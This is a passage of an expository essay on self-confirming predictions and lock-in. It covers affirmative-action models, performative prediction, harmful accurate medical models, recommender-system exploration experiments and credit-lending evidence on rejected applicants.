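About 78% of the majority and 44% of the minority get the job. Now suppose the government requires employers to give the job to equal shares of both groups. If the minority is below about 5% of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to keep the majority's standard unchanged and give the job to minority workers with unclear test results and to some who fail. This gives minority workers less reason to qualify. Fewer do, so employers have to accept more of those who fail, which further reduces the incentive to qualify. The process stops when employers accept 61% of the minority workers who fail the test. An unqualified minority worker then has a 69% chance of getting the job, and only 28% of the minority qualify, compared with 63% before the quota.

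Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The two groups get the better job at the same rate, but employers have a lower opinion of the minority than they did before, and that opinion is accurate. If the government dropped the quota, employers would return to their old standard. A fair outcome, with 72% of both groups qualified, also satisfies the quota in this example, but it is unstable because even slight pessimism among employers about the minority leads away from it.

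Quotas don't always do this. Coate and Loury prove that a quota must eliminate the stereotype if a lower standard always increases the share of a group that gets the better job, even after workers adjust their investment. They suggest this is likely when the test reveals little about who is qualified, or when qualifying would be a poor investment for the average worker under any standard. They generally prefer temporary subsidies for workers, but make an exception for groups so distrusted that none of their members get the better job. No reward for success can motivate people who think success is impossible, so a quota may be the only remedy.

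The lending example fits this exception. Suppose the majority is in the good equilibrium, where the lender approves 66% of applicants, and the lender must now also approve 66% of applicants from a small minority in which nobody has invested. It approves all the minority applicants who pass and about half of those who fail. If minority applicants anticipate this, 29% of them invest in the first year. The lender can then approve fewer of those who fail, and 39% invest in the second year. That is above one third, so the lender would keep approving those who pass even if the quota ended then. Investment would rise to 60%.

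Laboratory evidence on the patronising equilibrium is limited but mildly encouraging. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the outcome in which the quota removes the stereotype. When the theory predicted a patronising equilibrium, their subjects invested more than predicted. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect, a tendency to overvalue a sure thing. In the example above, qualifying makes the job certain under the quota. They published the same findings the following year in a journal article, *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008).

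Work on courts supports the case for one test standard. In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020), people decide whether to commit a crime, and a court then sees noisy evidence about each person. One group has worse legal job prospects and so a higher crime rate. A court that wanted only accurate verdicts would convict members of this group on weaker evidence. But people can't control their group's crime rate, so using it distorts their incentives to obey the law. Jung and colleagues prove that a court trying to minimise crime should commit to the same standard of evidence for both groups, at least if the evidence is equally informative about each. A lender that made the same commitment would reach the 60% equilibrium if applicants believed it. If the lender used an automated score, a regulator could check its records to see whether it kept the commitment.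 Coate and Loury thought such checks were impractical for human judgements.

### Performative prediction

In computer science, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general theory of predictions that change what they predict, known as performative predictions. The theory makes no assumption about why people respond. Examples in the paper include traffic forecasts, which change the routes drivers take, and share price predictions, which affect trading and so the prices themselves.

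Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, for instance its squared error. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues then define two properties:

- A model θ_S is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ_S). Retraining on these data gives the same model again.
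- A model θ_O is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

A stable model outperforms the alternatives on the data its own predictions help create, but an alternative might have done better on the different data it would have created. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a stable model's risk is therefore never lower than an optimal model's.

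A numerical version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. Half of all cases have the feature X = 1 and half have X = −1. The model predicts that an event will happen with probability ½ + θX, but the prediction affects the true probability, which is ½ + 0.2X + 0.25θX. Suppose the first model has θ = 0. Retraining on the resulting data gives θ = 0.2, the next round gives 0.25, and the sequence approaches 0.267. With θ = 0.267, the model predicts 76.7% for cases with X = 1, and the event happens in 76.7% of them. This stable model has an average squared error of 0.179.

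The optimal model has θ = 0.4. It predicts 90% for cases with X = 1, but the event then happens in only 80% of them. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.170, because its extreme predictions make the outcomes less variable and so easier to predict. Retraining would never lead to this model, because 80% fits the data the model produces better than 90% does.

In this example, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model by three quarters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever the data don't respond too strongly to the model. They call D ε-sensitive if changing the model by some amount never changes the data by more than ε times that amount. (They measure changes in the data by the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other.) If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards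 everywhere by at least γ, and its slope changes by at most β per unit change in the data or the model, then retraining converges to a single stable model when

ε < γ/β.

They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions doesn't hold. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to neural networks by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

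The lending example violates the sensitivity condition because the share who invest jumps from 0% to 60% when the lender's estimate of that share rises from just below one third to just above it. Retraining still converges, but the result depends on the lender's initial estimate. A lender that starts at 30% ends at 0%, and one that starts at 35% ends at 60%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under the sensitivity condition and some further assumptions. Without such conditions, the two may be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) argues that developers should minimise performative risk directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing, and identifies conditions under which this is feasible. The developer has to learn how the data would change in response to models it hasn't yet used, which retraining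 alone doesn't reveal.

Optimality also depends on what the loss measures. If the lender judges its model by prediction error, the bad equilibrium in the lending example is performatively optimal. The model correctly predicts that everyone would default, so its error is zero. In the good equilibrium, the error is higher because the lender can't tell which 18% of its borrowers will default. The good equilibrium scores better only if the measure counts profit or the benefit to applicants.

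### Accurate predictions that harm patients

This problem is particularly difficult in medicine, because doctors often treat a model's accuracy as a reason to trust it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts from past records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

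Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When the hospital treated everyone, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Without treatment, the figures would be 60% and 20%. Under the new policy, average survival falls from 50% to 40%. Yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap between the two groups' survival rates has widened.

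AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors give a drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, those patients have fewer heart attacks, so the model ranks patients less accurately. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and outcomes changed when the hospital began using the model.

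| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. If a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, AUC cannot fall, regardless of how the model performed on past records. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which harmful models of this kind arose without extreme assumptions, sometimes with AUC gains above 0.1. These results are theoretical and the radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating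 patients with a poor outlook.

Calibration, which compares predicted with actual frequencies, gives a better warning. The hospital's model learned from treated patients, so it predicts 40% survival for fast tumours, but only 20% now survive. A calibration failure shows only that outcomes have changed, though, so a model that saved lives would also fail the check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes.

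Many hospitals would respond to the failure by retraining the model. The new version predicts 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, doctors withhold radiotherapy as before, and 20% survive. The model is now well calibrated and performatively stable, so the hospital no longer has a warning that something is wrong, even though withholding radiotherapy still harms these patients.

### Is the belief mistaken?

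If nobody in a group invests, a lender is right to expect no repayments from it now, but would be wrong to conclude that the group could never repay. Coate and Loury say the error in stereotypes is to attribute to a group's inherent limits a difference that one's own behaviour helps to produce. But they stress that employers can be trapped without making this error. A small lender could know that 60% of the group would invest if all lenders were more generous, and still lose money by being generous alone. This is a coordination problem, so correcting the lender's beliefs would not solve it.

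Pessimism about other policies may also be justified. Suppose the cost of investing were spread between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. Even if the lender approved everyone who passed, only 30% of the group would invest, and 56% of those who passed would repay, which is below the break-even rate. Refusing everyone would then be the only equilibrium. A lender that refuses everyone has the same records under either range of costs.

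A small trial could help a lender that knew what to look for. If it announced a 5% approval rate, 8.5% of its borrowers would repay in the first case and about 4.4% in the second, and a few hundred loans would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. A lender that only compared its repayment rate with 60% would stop, but it could instead use the number of people who responded to a slightly better chance of approval to estimate how many would respond to a much better one. It would have to extrapolate from 3% of people investing to 60%, which works only if the lender is right about how costs are spread across the rest of the group.

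The hospital is in an easier position. Its retrained model is right that 20% of patients with fast tumours survive under current practice, but it would be a mistake to assume that the rate would stay the same whatever the hospital did. A small randomised trial could reveal this mistake, because each patient's survival depends on their own treatment and not on what patients in general expected. A small trial could also help a lender whose borrowers default because it charged them too much. If it offered a few of them the ordinary rate, it would see them repay.

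## Evidence from recommender systems

Companies that run recommender systems lose little by testing their systems' beliefs. A video app that shows someone an unwanted video loses a few seconds of their attention, whereas a lender that lends to a doubtful borrower may lose the whole loan. The largest apps also have enough users to measure effects of less than a tenth of a percent. Their experiments therefore provide some of the best evidence on lock-in.

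Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, give the example of a user who would enjoy basketball videos but has never seen one on the platform. To call this lock-in, we would need to know that the system underestimates the user's interest and shows too little basketball to correct that estimate. We would also want to test the estimate by forcing a few basketball videos into the feed. If it was too low, the user should watch them, and the system should keep recommending basketball after the forcing stops.

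A narrow feed is weak evidence of an untested belief by itself, because some people have narrow tastes. Even if forcing the system to show a user basketball videos produces a lasting change, the evidence is inconclusive, because the user may have acquired a taste for basketball from those videos.

### A campaign that told people to go to bed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, study forced exposure that had a different purpose. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, wanted to discourage late-night viewing. Its campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, used short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

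The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the ranking score of the reminder clips, which made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. The bonus stopped once the user had received one reminder, so each user saw at most one boosted reminder in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

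Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 controls. A reminder reached 18.48% of the treated users and 2.26% of the controls. Because most treated users never received one, they report each effect in two ways. The first is the difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to treatment and the whole control group. The second divides that difference by the 16.22-percentage-point difference in exposure to estimate the effect on users who received a reminder only because of the boost.

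| Outcome | Everyone assigned | Users exposed because of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use, campaign week | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use, campaign week | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Late-night use, one week later | +6.93% | +43.14% |
| Late-night use, eight weeks later | +3.60% | +22.33% |
| Total use, six weeks later | +0.85% | +5.27% |
| Total use, eight weeks later | No clear effect | No clear effect |

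The campaign therefore did the opposite of what the platform intended. The percentages in the last column are somewhat inflated, because they compare the increase with the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. The 93% increase would be roughly 60% if compared with the average for those who did, which is still a very large response to one short clip.

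### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and related content. The reminders revealed this interest, and the system changed its recommendations to match. Their mathematical model explains why it might not have done so earlier. Write θ for the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and m₀ for the platform's estimate of it, which is also the share it shows. After new data arrive, the estimate becomes on average

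m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ,

where ω is larger when the data reveal more about the user's taste. Changing the recommendations has a cost, such as retraining or engineering work, so the platform does it only if m differs from m₀ by more than some threshold Δ. The inaction zone is the range of estimates that are too close to the old one to justify a change.

Suppose θ is 0.6, m₀ is 0.2 and Δ is 0.1. Ordinary viewing reveals little about a taste that the feed rarely serves, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate then rises only to 0.24, and the platform changes nothing. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.4, and the platform starts showing twice as much celebrity content and continues to do so after the campaign ends.

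Ordinary data do contradict the platform's estimate, but too weakly to make the platform act, so this is not a self-confirming equilibrium. The mistake may therefore be temporary. The model includes only one period of ordinary data, but if the platform kept accumulating such data, the fourth batch would move the estimate in this example out of the inaction zone. The mistake would be permanent only if ordinary data contained no information about the taste or the platform kept discarding what it learned.

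### What changed in the feed

The mix of recommendations changed across many of the platform's 38 content categories. Among all users assigned to treatment, games rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%, a relative increase of 3.9%, and stayed there for the next eight weeks. Anime and sports also gained share, while books, cars and news lost it. Categories that often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign tended to gain most, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the system had updated its estimates of users' tastes.

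The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, which is odd if the system had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. Perhaps people who stay up late tend to watch more games and anime. In that case, a new habit of staying up would shift the mix in the same way, even if the system had never been wrong about anyone's taste. Comparing feeds at the same hour would help separate the two explanations.

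Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations. If the clips had only been a novelty, or had persuaded people that late-night viewing was fun, the researchers would expect the effect to fade soon after the campaign and to stay close to the clips' subject. Instead, it lasted for weeks and spread to other categories. The clips might also have advertised celebrity content. To check this, the researchers separated what the system recommended from how often users watched it. Recommendations increased most in categories linked to celebrities, but users became more likely to watch what was recommended in almost every category, linked or not. Advertising should have had more effect on the linked categories.

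The boosted ranking system doesn't select live streams, and viewing of these did not change, so users had probably not just come to like the whole app more. Users who never opened the app at night also showed no effect, as expected.

Spillovers between the groups are possible because the platform trains its models on everyone's data. If what the system learned from treated users also changed the control group's feeds, the two groups would look more alike, and the study would underestimate the effect. Luo and colleagues expect this problem to be small because only a tenth of users were treated.

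### Did the study observe a false belief?

Luo and colleagues did not observe the recommender's estimates of users' tastes, and they acknowledge that they can't directly measure how far those estimates were from what users liked. Instead, they sorted users by how much celebrity content the system had recommended to them before the campaign. They expected the largest change among users in the middle, for whom the system's estimates were presumably least certain. The share of celebrity content rose most in the two groups just below the top, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but none of the differences from the top group was statistically significant.

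If the reminders gave people a new taste or habit, the system would follow it, and the records would look much the same as if it had detected an existing one. The effect on late-night use fell by about three quarters over eight weeks. A fading habit would explain this at least as well as a corrected estimate would. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analyses viewing on TikTok and finds that recommendations there don't reflect what a user has just done. This is some reason to doubt that a single clip could reshape a feed within days, although the Chinese platform may work differently.

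The experiment is good evidence that a tiny change in ranking raised usage for weeks, but lock-in is only one plausible explanation. The platform could test for lock-in by keeping the campaign week's data out of training for a random half of the treated users. If late-night use stayed as high in that half as in the other, the cause would be a change in the users rather than the system's learning.

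If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign failed because correcting the belief made the system better at predicting what would keep people watching at 3 a.m., and it showed them more of it. Its earlier, less accurate predictions would have been helping them sleep. Some users may have responded as the platform hoped. Among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but the difference was only marginally significant.

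### What simulations assume about users

In a simulation, the researcher decides what users like and can therefore see exactly where the recommender goes wrong, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions about users' tastes. In 2018, Allison Chaney and colleagues simulated users with fixed tastes that they only partly knew themselves. Recommenders trained on choices they had already influenced could misjudge these tastes but not change them, and they made users behave more alike without making them better off. In 2019, Ray Jiang and colleagues assumed that people's interests change in response to what they see and click. They found that interests could drift to extremes, and a recommender could help create the taste it predicted.

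Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, based their simulated shoppers on Amazon purchase histories and regularly retrained the recommenders. A shopper bought a recommended product with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the shopper chose from a separate list made up of 40% popular products, 40% products the shopper had bought before and 20% unfamiliar products picked at random. In the simulation, the feedback loop made each shopper's purchases more varied but concentrated total sales on fewer products.

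Four months later, the same group reconsidered the first of these findings in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), adding data on music listening and following users over time. Higher adoption of recommendations could still go with more varied choices at the end of the simulation. But at any fixed adoption rate, each person's choices became less varied over time with every recommender they tested. The earlier finding had come from comparing different adoption rates at a single point in time.

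These results are evidence of narrowing but not of false beliefs, because the simulated shoppers have no lasting hidden taste for the recommender to miss. Apart from returning to past purchases, they choose by popularity, rarity and chance. The adoption rate affected the initial variety of their choices more than the later trend. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the assumption that people return to popular and familiar things, whatever the recommender does.

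Language models can simulate users whose interests develop in less predictable ways. In *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a simulated user who liked history watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it wasn't about them. Feeds stayed most varied when the recommender made full use of the interests users stated at the start. *PersonaAct* (2026) tested how easily simulated users could escape an established niche on three real platforms, Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. Their ability to escape depended on both the platform and the simulated user's habits.

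### Giving neglected videos a chance

Platforms can also turn on exploration for randomly chosen users and measure the result. But an ordinary experiment misses much of the benefit, because the recommender can show good videos discovered by the test group to the control group too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) solved this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by randomly dividing the videos as well as the users. For instance, 5% of users could see only one 5% of the videos, while another 5% of users could see only a different 5%.

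The control group got the usual recommender, which had no explicit exploration. In the treatment group, the recommender reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. A video was no longer eligible for these places once it had received a set number of positive responses. The researchers then counted how many videos succeeded without a reserved place.

Over three months, 48% more videos in the treatment group passed 10,000 further positive responses, and 54% more passed 10 million. The usual system had apparently been overlooking potential hits as well as niche videos. These videos kept attracting viewers after the forced exposure ended, as one would expect if the system had underestimated their appeal. However, creators in the treatment group also responded by making more successful videos, so some of the increase came from new videos rather than neglected ones.

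Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random share of all videos from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell. Hiding more videos caused a larger drop, and the drop grew over time. The researchers infer that exploration, which enlarges the choice, should raise satisfaction. This inference is less certain than the measured drop, because hiding established videos isn't the exact reverse of finding new ones.

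Other experiments that divided both users and videos found that exploration caused little short-term loss. *Online Matching* (2023) reports that exploring a pool of roughly ten million recent videos reduced engagement by 0.05%. In a month-long test, *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) found that creators uploaded more and that viewers spent 5.5% more time on videos from small creators. On the shopping site Taobao, *Towards Sustainable Growth* (2026) randomised which new products received extra support and found that those products did 20% better on its longer-term measure of performance.

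### Does the recommender learn anything from exploring?

Exploration changes what people see and what the system learns, and most experiments measure both effects together. Mahajan and colleagues separated them in a four-week test on Facebook Watch, a video service. They trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of data, but only one model's data included responses to exploratory videos, which came from creators new to the user. They then used each model for one group of users who saw exploratory videos and another group who didn't. The table shows the change in engagement.

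| Exploratory videos in the feed | Model trained without exploratory data | Model trained with exploratory data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | +0.28% |
| About 6% | −0.53% | No clear change |

The top right cell is the most informative. These users saw no exploratory videos, so the videos can't have given them new tastes or habits. They watched more because the model had better estimates. This is stronger evidence of mistaken beliefs than the sleep-reminder study. However, the effect is small, and it doesn't show that the system had misjudged these particular users, because the extra data came from other people.

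The benefits were larger when the system both explored and learned. Mahajan and colleagues counted how often users formed a lasting connection with a creator, meaning they repeatedly engaged with the creator's videos. Exploratory videos alone raised this by 0.55% and the better-informed model alone had no clear effect, but together they raised it by 3.50%.

Su and colleagues ran a similar comparison for three months. They trained one model on data from a recommender that explored and another on data from one that didn't, then used both in the same system without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its advantage kept growing. Ordinary data were evidently not enough for the other model to catch up, as one would expect under lock-in. But the exploring recommender was still collecting data too, so this doesn't show that the other model would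 never have caught up.

Kuaishou, another Chinese video platform, has made random tests a permanent part of its system. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform occasionally picks a video at random from the whole pool and inserts it at a random place in someone's feed. The researchers used an earlier public dataset of such insertions to compare a standard model with one that also learned from random videos. They scored each model by its AUC, calculated separately for each user.

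| Model | Videos the recommender chose | Videos chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 0.615 | 0.637 |

On random videos, the standard model did only a little better than guessing. The other model did better, which shows that people's reactions to those videos were partly predictable and that the standard model had missed something it could have learned. The standard model was a simple one chosen for comparison, not the one Kuaishou uses. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method in the live app, daily users rose by 0.069%, and the number of categories in which users showed a clear interest rose by 0.097%. The test compared the whole method with the existing system, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the random videos.

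### Finding interests a user hasn't shown

Some companies try to guess a user's hidden interests instead of picking videos at random. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google language model reads a user's viewing history, summarises their interests and suggests new topics. In live tests on a large video platform, viewers became more satisfied and explored more. But these gains could have come from better summaries of known interests rather than from the new topics, so they don't show that the platform had underestimated viewers' interest in those topics.

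Where new suggestions come from also matters. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that some exploratory models learn which new interests to try from past behaviour on the platform, so the feedback loop still affects them. The shopping app Dewu instead used people's recent searches to suggest new interests. According to *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the app's other recommendation channels quickly picked up interests revealed this way. Switching off the new channel for some users would show whether those interests remained in their feeds.

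Data from other services can reveal a user's interests before a platform tests them with experimental videos. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), an AI agent recommended videos to match interests that participants might have but hadn't shown on YouTube. When the agent had only their YouTube history, 45.3% of its recommendations were successful. When it could also use their Google searches, Amazon activity and Twitter posts, 58.3% were. Participants judged the videos without knowing which data the agent had used.

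## Evidence from lending

Testing a belief costs a lender much more than it costs a video app, so large random tests are rare in published research on lending. Much of the evidence is indirect as a result.

People often confuse three claims about rejected applicants: that lenders have no repayment data on them, that lenders' estimates for them are wrong, and that the estimates stay wrong because of the rejections. Estimates can be accurate without repayment data, since a model may extrapolate well from the people who got loans. They may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the rejections. Lock-in refers only to the third claim, that rejections keep the error going.

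### Approving people the lender would normally refuse

The most direct test is to approve applicants without looking at their scores. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applicants this way to see how applicants in general would repay. About 66% of them fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers it had approved by score.

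These figures suggest that most of Monedo's refusals were right. The company normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If it would have approved the same share of the random sample, and those loans went bad at the usual rate of 39%, then 73% to 84% of the remaining loans must have gone bad to produce the overall rate of 66%. This calculation is rough because Monedo's applicants and approval rate may have changed over the years.

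Monedo's data also show that a model can be wrong about people missing from its training data. Using only the most important variables, Kozodoi and colleagues trained one simple model on approved borrowers and another on the random loans. The second did better on all four of their measures, even though approved borrowers outnumbered random ones by about twenty to one.

However, the model trained on approved borrowers was too optimistic on average, the opposite of the lender's mistake about group B. This kind of error tends to correct itself, like the overestimate for group C. The model could still be too pessimistic about some smaller groups, and those groups could keep being denied loans. To find them, a researcher would have to compare predicted and actual repayment for each group.

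*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger trial, run with a Nigerian company that lends through a smartphone app. The company approved half of the 46,937 new applicants in the trial whatever their credit score, unless it suspected fraud. The limit on a first loan ranged from about $3 to $36, and borrowers usually had 28 days to repay at 15% to 22% interest a month.

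The researchers mainly wanted to know how the loans affected people's lives, so they surveyed 1,618 of the applicants about three months later. Among people whose scores were too low for normal approval, automatic approval raised an index of well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because they reported less depression. It had no clear effect on their income or spending.

In the survey sample, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. These figures combine people the company would have approved anyway with people it would have refused, so they don't show whether the refusals would have been mistakes. Some low scorers must have repaid one loan and taken another, because automatic approval increased their average borrowing by about $30, the average limit on a first loan was only about $18, and the company doesn't lend again to people who default. But the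 company may have expected some of them to repay. A cutoff excludes people who are too likely to default, and lending to them can lose money overall even if many would repay.

### Testing a model on approved borrowers

Most lenders have no loans granted at random, so they test a new model on borrowers they have already approved. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, an earlier study of the same data, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) measured how misleading this can be. They trained a model on approved borrowers and tested it both on other approved borrowers and on the random sample.

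| Measure | Tested on approved borrowers | Tested on the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans among the 30% of people the model rated safest | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| AUC | 0.730 | 0.801 |

A lender that relied on the approved borrowers would expect about 16% of its new loans to go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. The lender in the group B example needs 80% of its borrowers to repay, so at these rates it would expect a profit but make a loss.

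The AUC, by contrast, was too low when measured only on approved borrowers. The model was better at ranking applicants in general, probably because Monedo had already screened out the most obviously risky people, leaving a group who were harder to tell apart. The usual test can therefore understate both how well a model ranks people and how risky the loans are.

AUC on approved borrowers was also useless for choosing between models. The researchers ranked 28 versions of one method by this AUC and again by AUC on the random sample, and the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. The versions apparently differed enough to rank, since another measure that needed no outcomes for rejected applicants had a correlation of 0.41 with the results on the random sample. That measure was based on whether the borrowers a revised model would no longer approve had mostly failed to repay.

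In the 2024 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues propose a better test that includes the rejected applicants. It draws a random outcome for each of them, based on an existing model's estimate of their probability of default, and then scores the new model on both the real and simulated outcomes. It repeats the draw and the scoring many times and averages the results. This reduced the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

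To estimate what this is worth, the researchers simulated a lender that uses such predictions to decide how many applicants to approve. They assumed an average loan of $375, interest of 17.3% and a loss of half the amount owed on each default. The better test earned the lender an extra $29.27 per loan, which they call an 8% improvement in profit. The 8% makes more sense as a share of the amount lent, because on these assumptions a loan with a 24% chance of default earns only about $12. The paper also puts the gain at no more than 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan, so the exact figure is doubtful.

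Even a large gain wouldn't show that the lender had been refusing good applicants. Tests on approved borrowers make lending look too safe, so a lender with better tests would presumably approve fewer people. The new test also relies on an existing model's estimates for the people it rejected. If that model estimated group B's repayment rate at 70%, the test would fill in repayments at about that rate and support the decision to refuse them.

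### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have also tried to improve the models themselves through reject inference, which means guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid and adding the guesses to the training data. The crudest version counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Suppose the lender that got 14 repayments from 20 loans to group B refused the next 80 applicants and recorded them all as defaults. Its estimate of the group's repayment rate would fall from 70% to 14% solely because of its own refusals, and it would then treat the lower estimate as evidence for refusing the group.

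Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine methods with simply ignoring rejected applicants. The table gives results for four of them on Monedo's random sample. The last column is an average over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
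| Label them by credit bureau rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble applicants in general | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected cases (the researchers' own method) | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine methods did better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. The most successful one first discards the rejected applicants who look least like approved borrowers. A simple model then labels the remaining cases it is most confident about, marking more of them as defaulters than as good borrowers because rejected applicants are riskier on average. Finally, a more flexible model learns from both the real and the guessed outcomes. In simulations, the method worked best when it labelled only 3% to 9% of the rejected applicants. Labelling all of them made the data more representative, but the harm from wrong guesses outweighed that benefit.

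The best method earned about $3 more per loan than ignoring the rejected applicants, on the same assumptions about loan size and losses. Earlier research had also found small benefits. John Banasik and Jonathan Crook had one of the few other datasets that included outcomes for people a lender would normally reject, and the 2019 paper by Kozodoi and colleagues lists their work among several studies that found little evidence that reject inference helps. Crook and Banasik also found that reweighting, a reject inference method, helped less when the lender approved a larger share of applicants, which makes sense because the lender then has fewer unknown outcomes to estimate.

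Reject inference can't do much about lock-in, because its guesses about rejected applicants come from patterns among the people who got loans. The guesses are useful if the same patterns hold for everyone else, but they can't reveal a group that repays more reliably than the model predicts. The most successful method even leaves out the applicants who differ most from approved borrowers, about whom the lender knows least.

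### Mistakes that missing data does not explain

Some lenders refuse profitable applicants, but not always for lack of data. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a British company that made small loans at annual interest rates of several hundred percent. Its branches assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by rotation, which was effectively random among examiners who could serve them. The examiners decided only whether to approve the loan. Being assigned to the most lenient examiner rather than the strictest raised an applicant's chance of taking out a loan by 36 percentage points.

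Researchers can use this variation to measure the value of borderline applicants. Suppose a strict examiner approves 60 out of 100 people and a lenient one approves 70 out of a similar 100. If the lenient examiner's group brings in £2,000 more in total, the ten extra borrowers are worth £200 each on average. Comparing all approved borrowers wouldn't reveal this, because one group may contain more people far above the cutoff.

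Dobbie and colleagues applied this method to 45,507 applicants and 254 examiners. Borderline immigrant applicants earned the company £570 more in the long run than borderline applicants born in Britain, and older borderline applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. Profits from borderline women and men did not differ significantly. The company could have made more money by approving more immigrants and older people, even if that meant approving fewer other applicants.

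The examiners' bonus rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Most of the company's profit, however, depended on whether customers kept borrowing over the next year or two. The bonus discouraged examiners from approving immigrants and older people, because they were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run.

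If the examiners had simply held a false stereotype about immigrants, the borderline immigrants they approved should also have had fewer early defaults than other borderline applicants. Dobbie and colleagues found no such difference, which suggests that the examiners judged early defaults correctly. The company had the data to see the problem, because its lenient examiners had approved many of these people. The researchers trained a model on long-run profits from the same records and estimated that using it for borderline decisions would earn the company about 61% more per applicant. They could not use their method to study people whom every examiner would refuse, or whose credit scores fell below the company's minimum.

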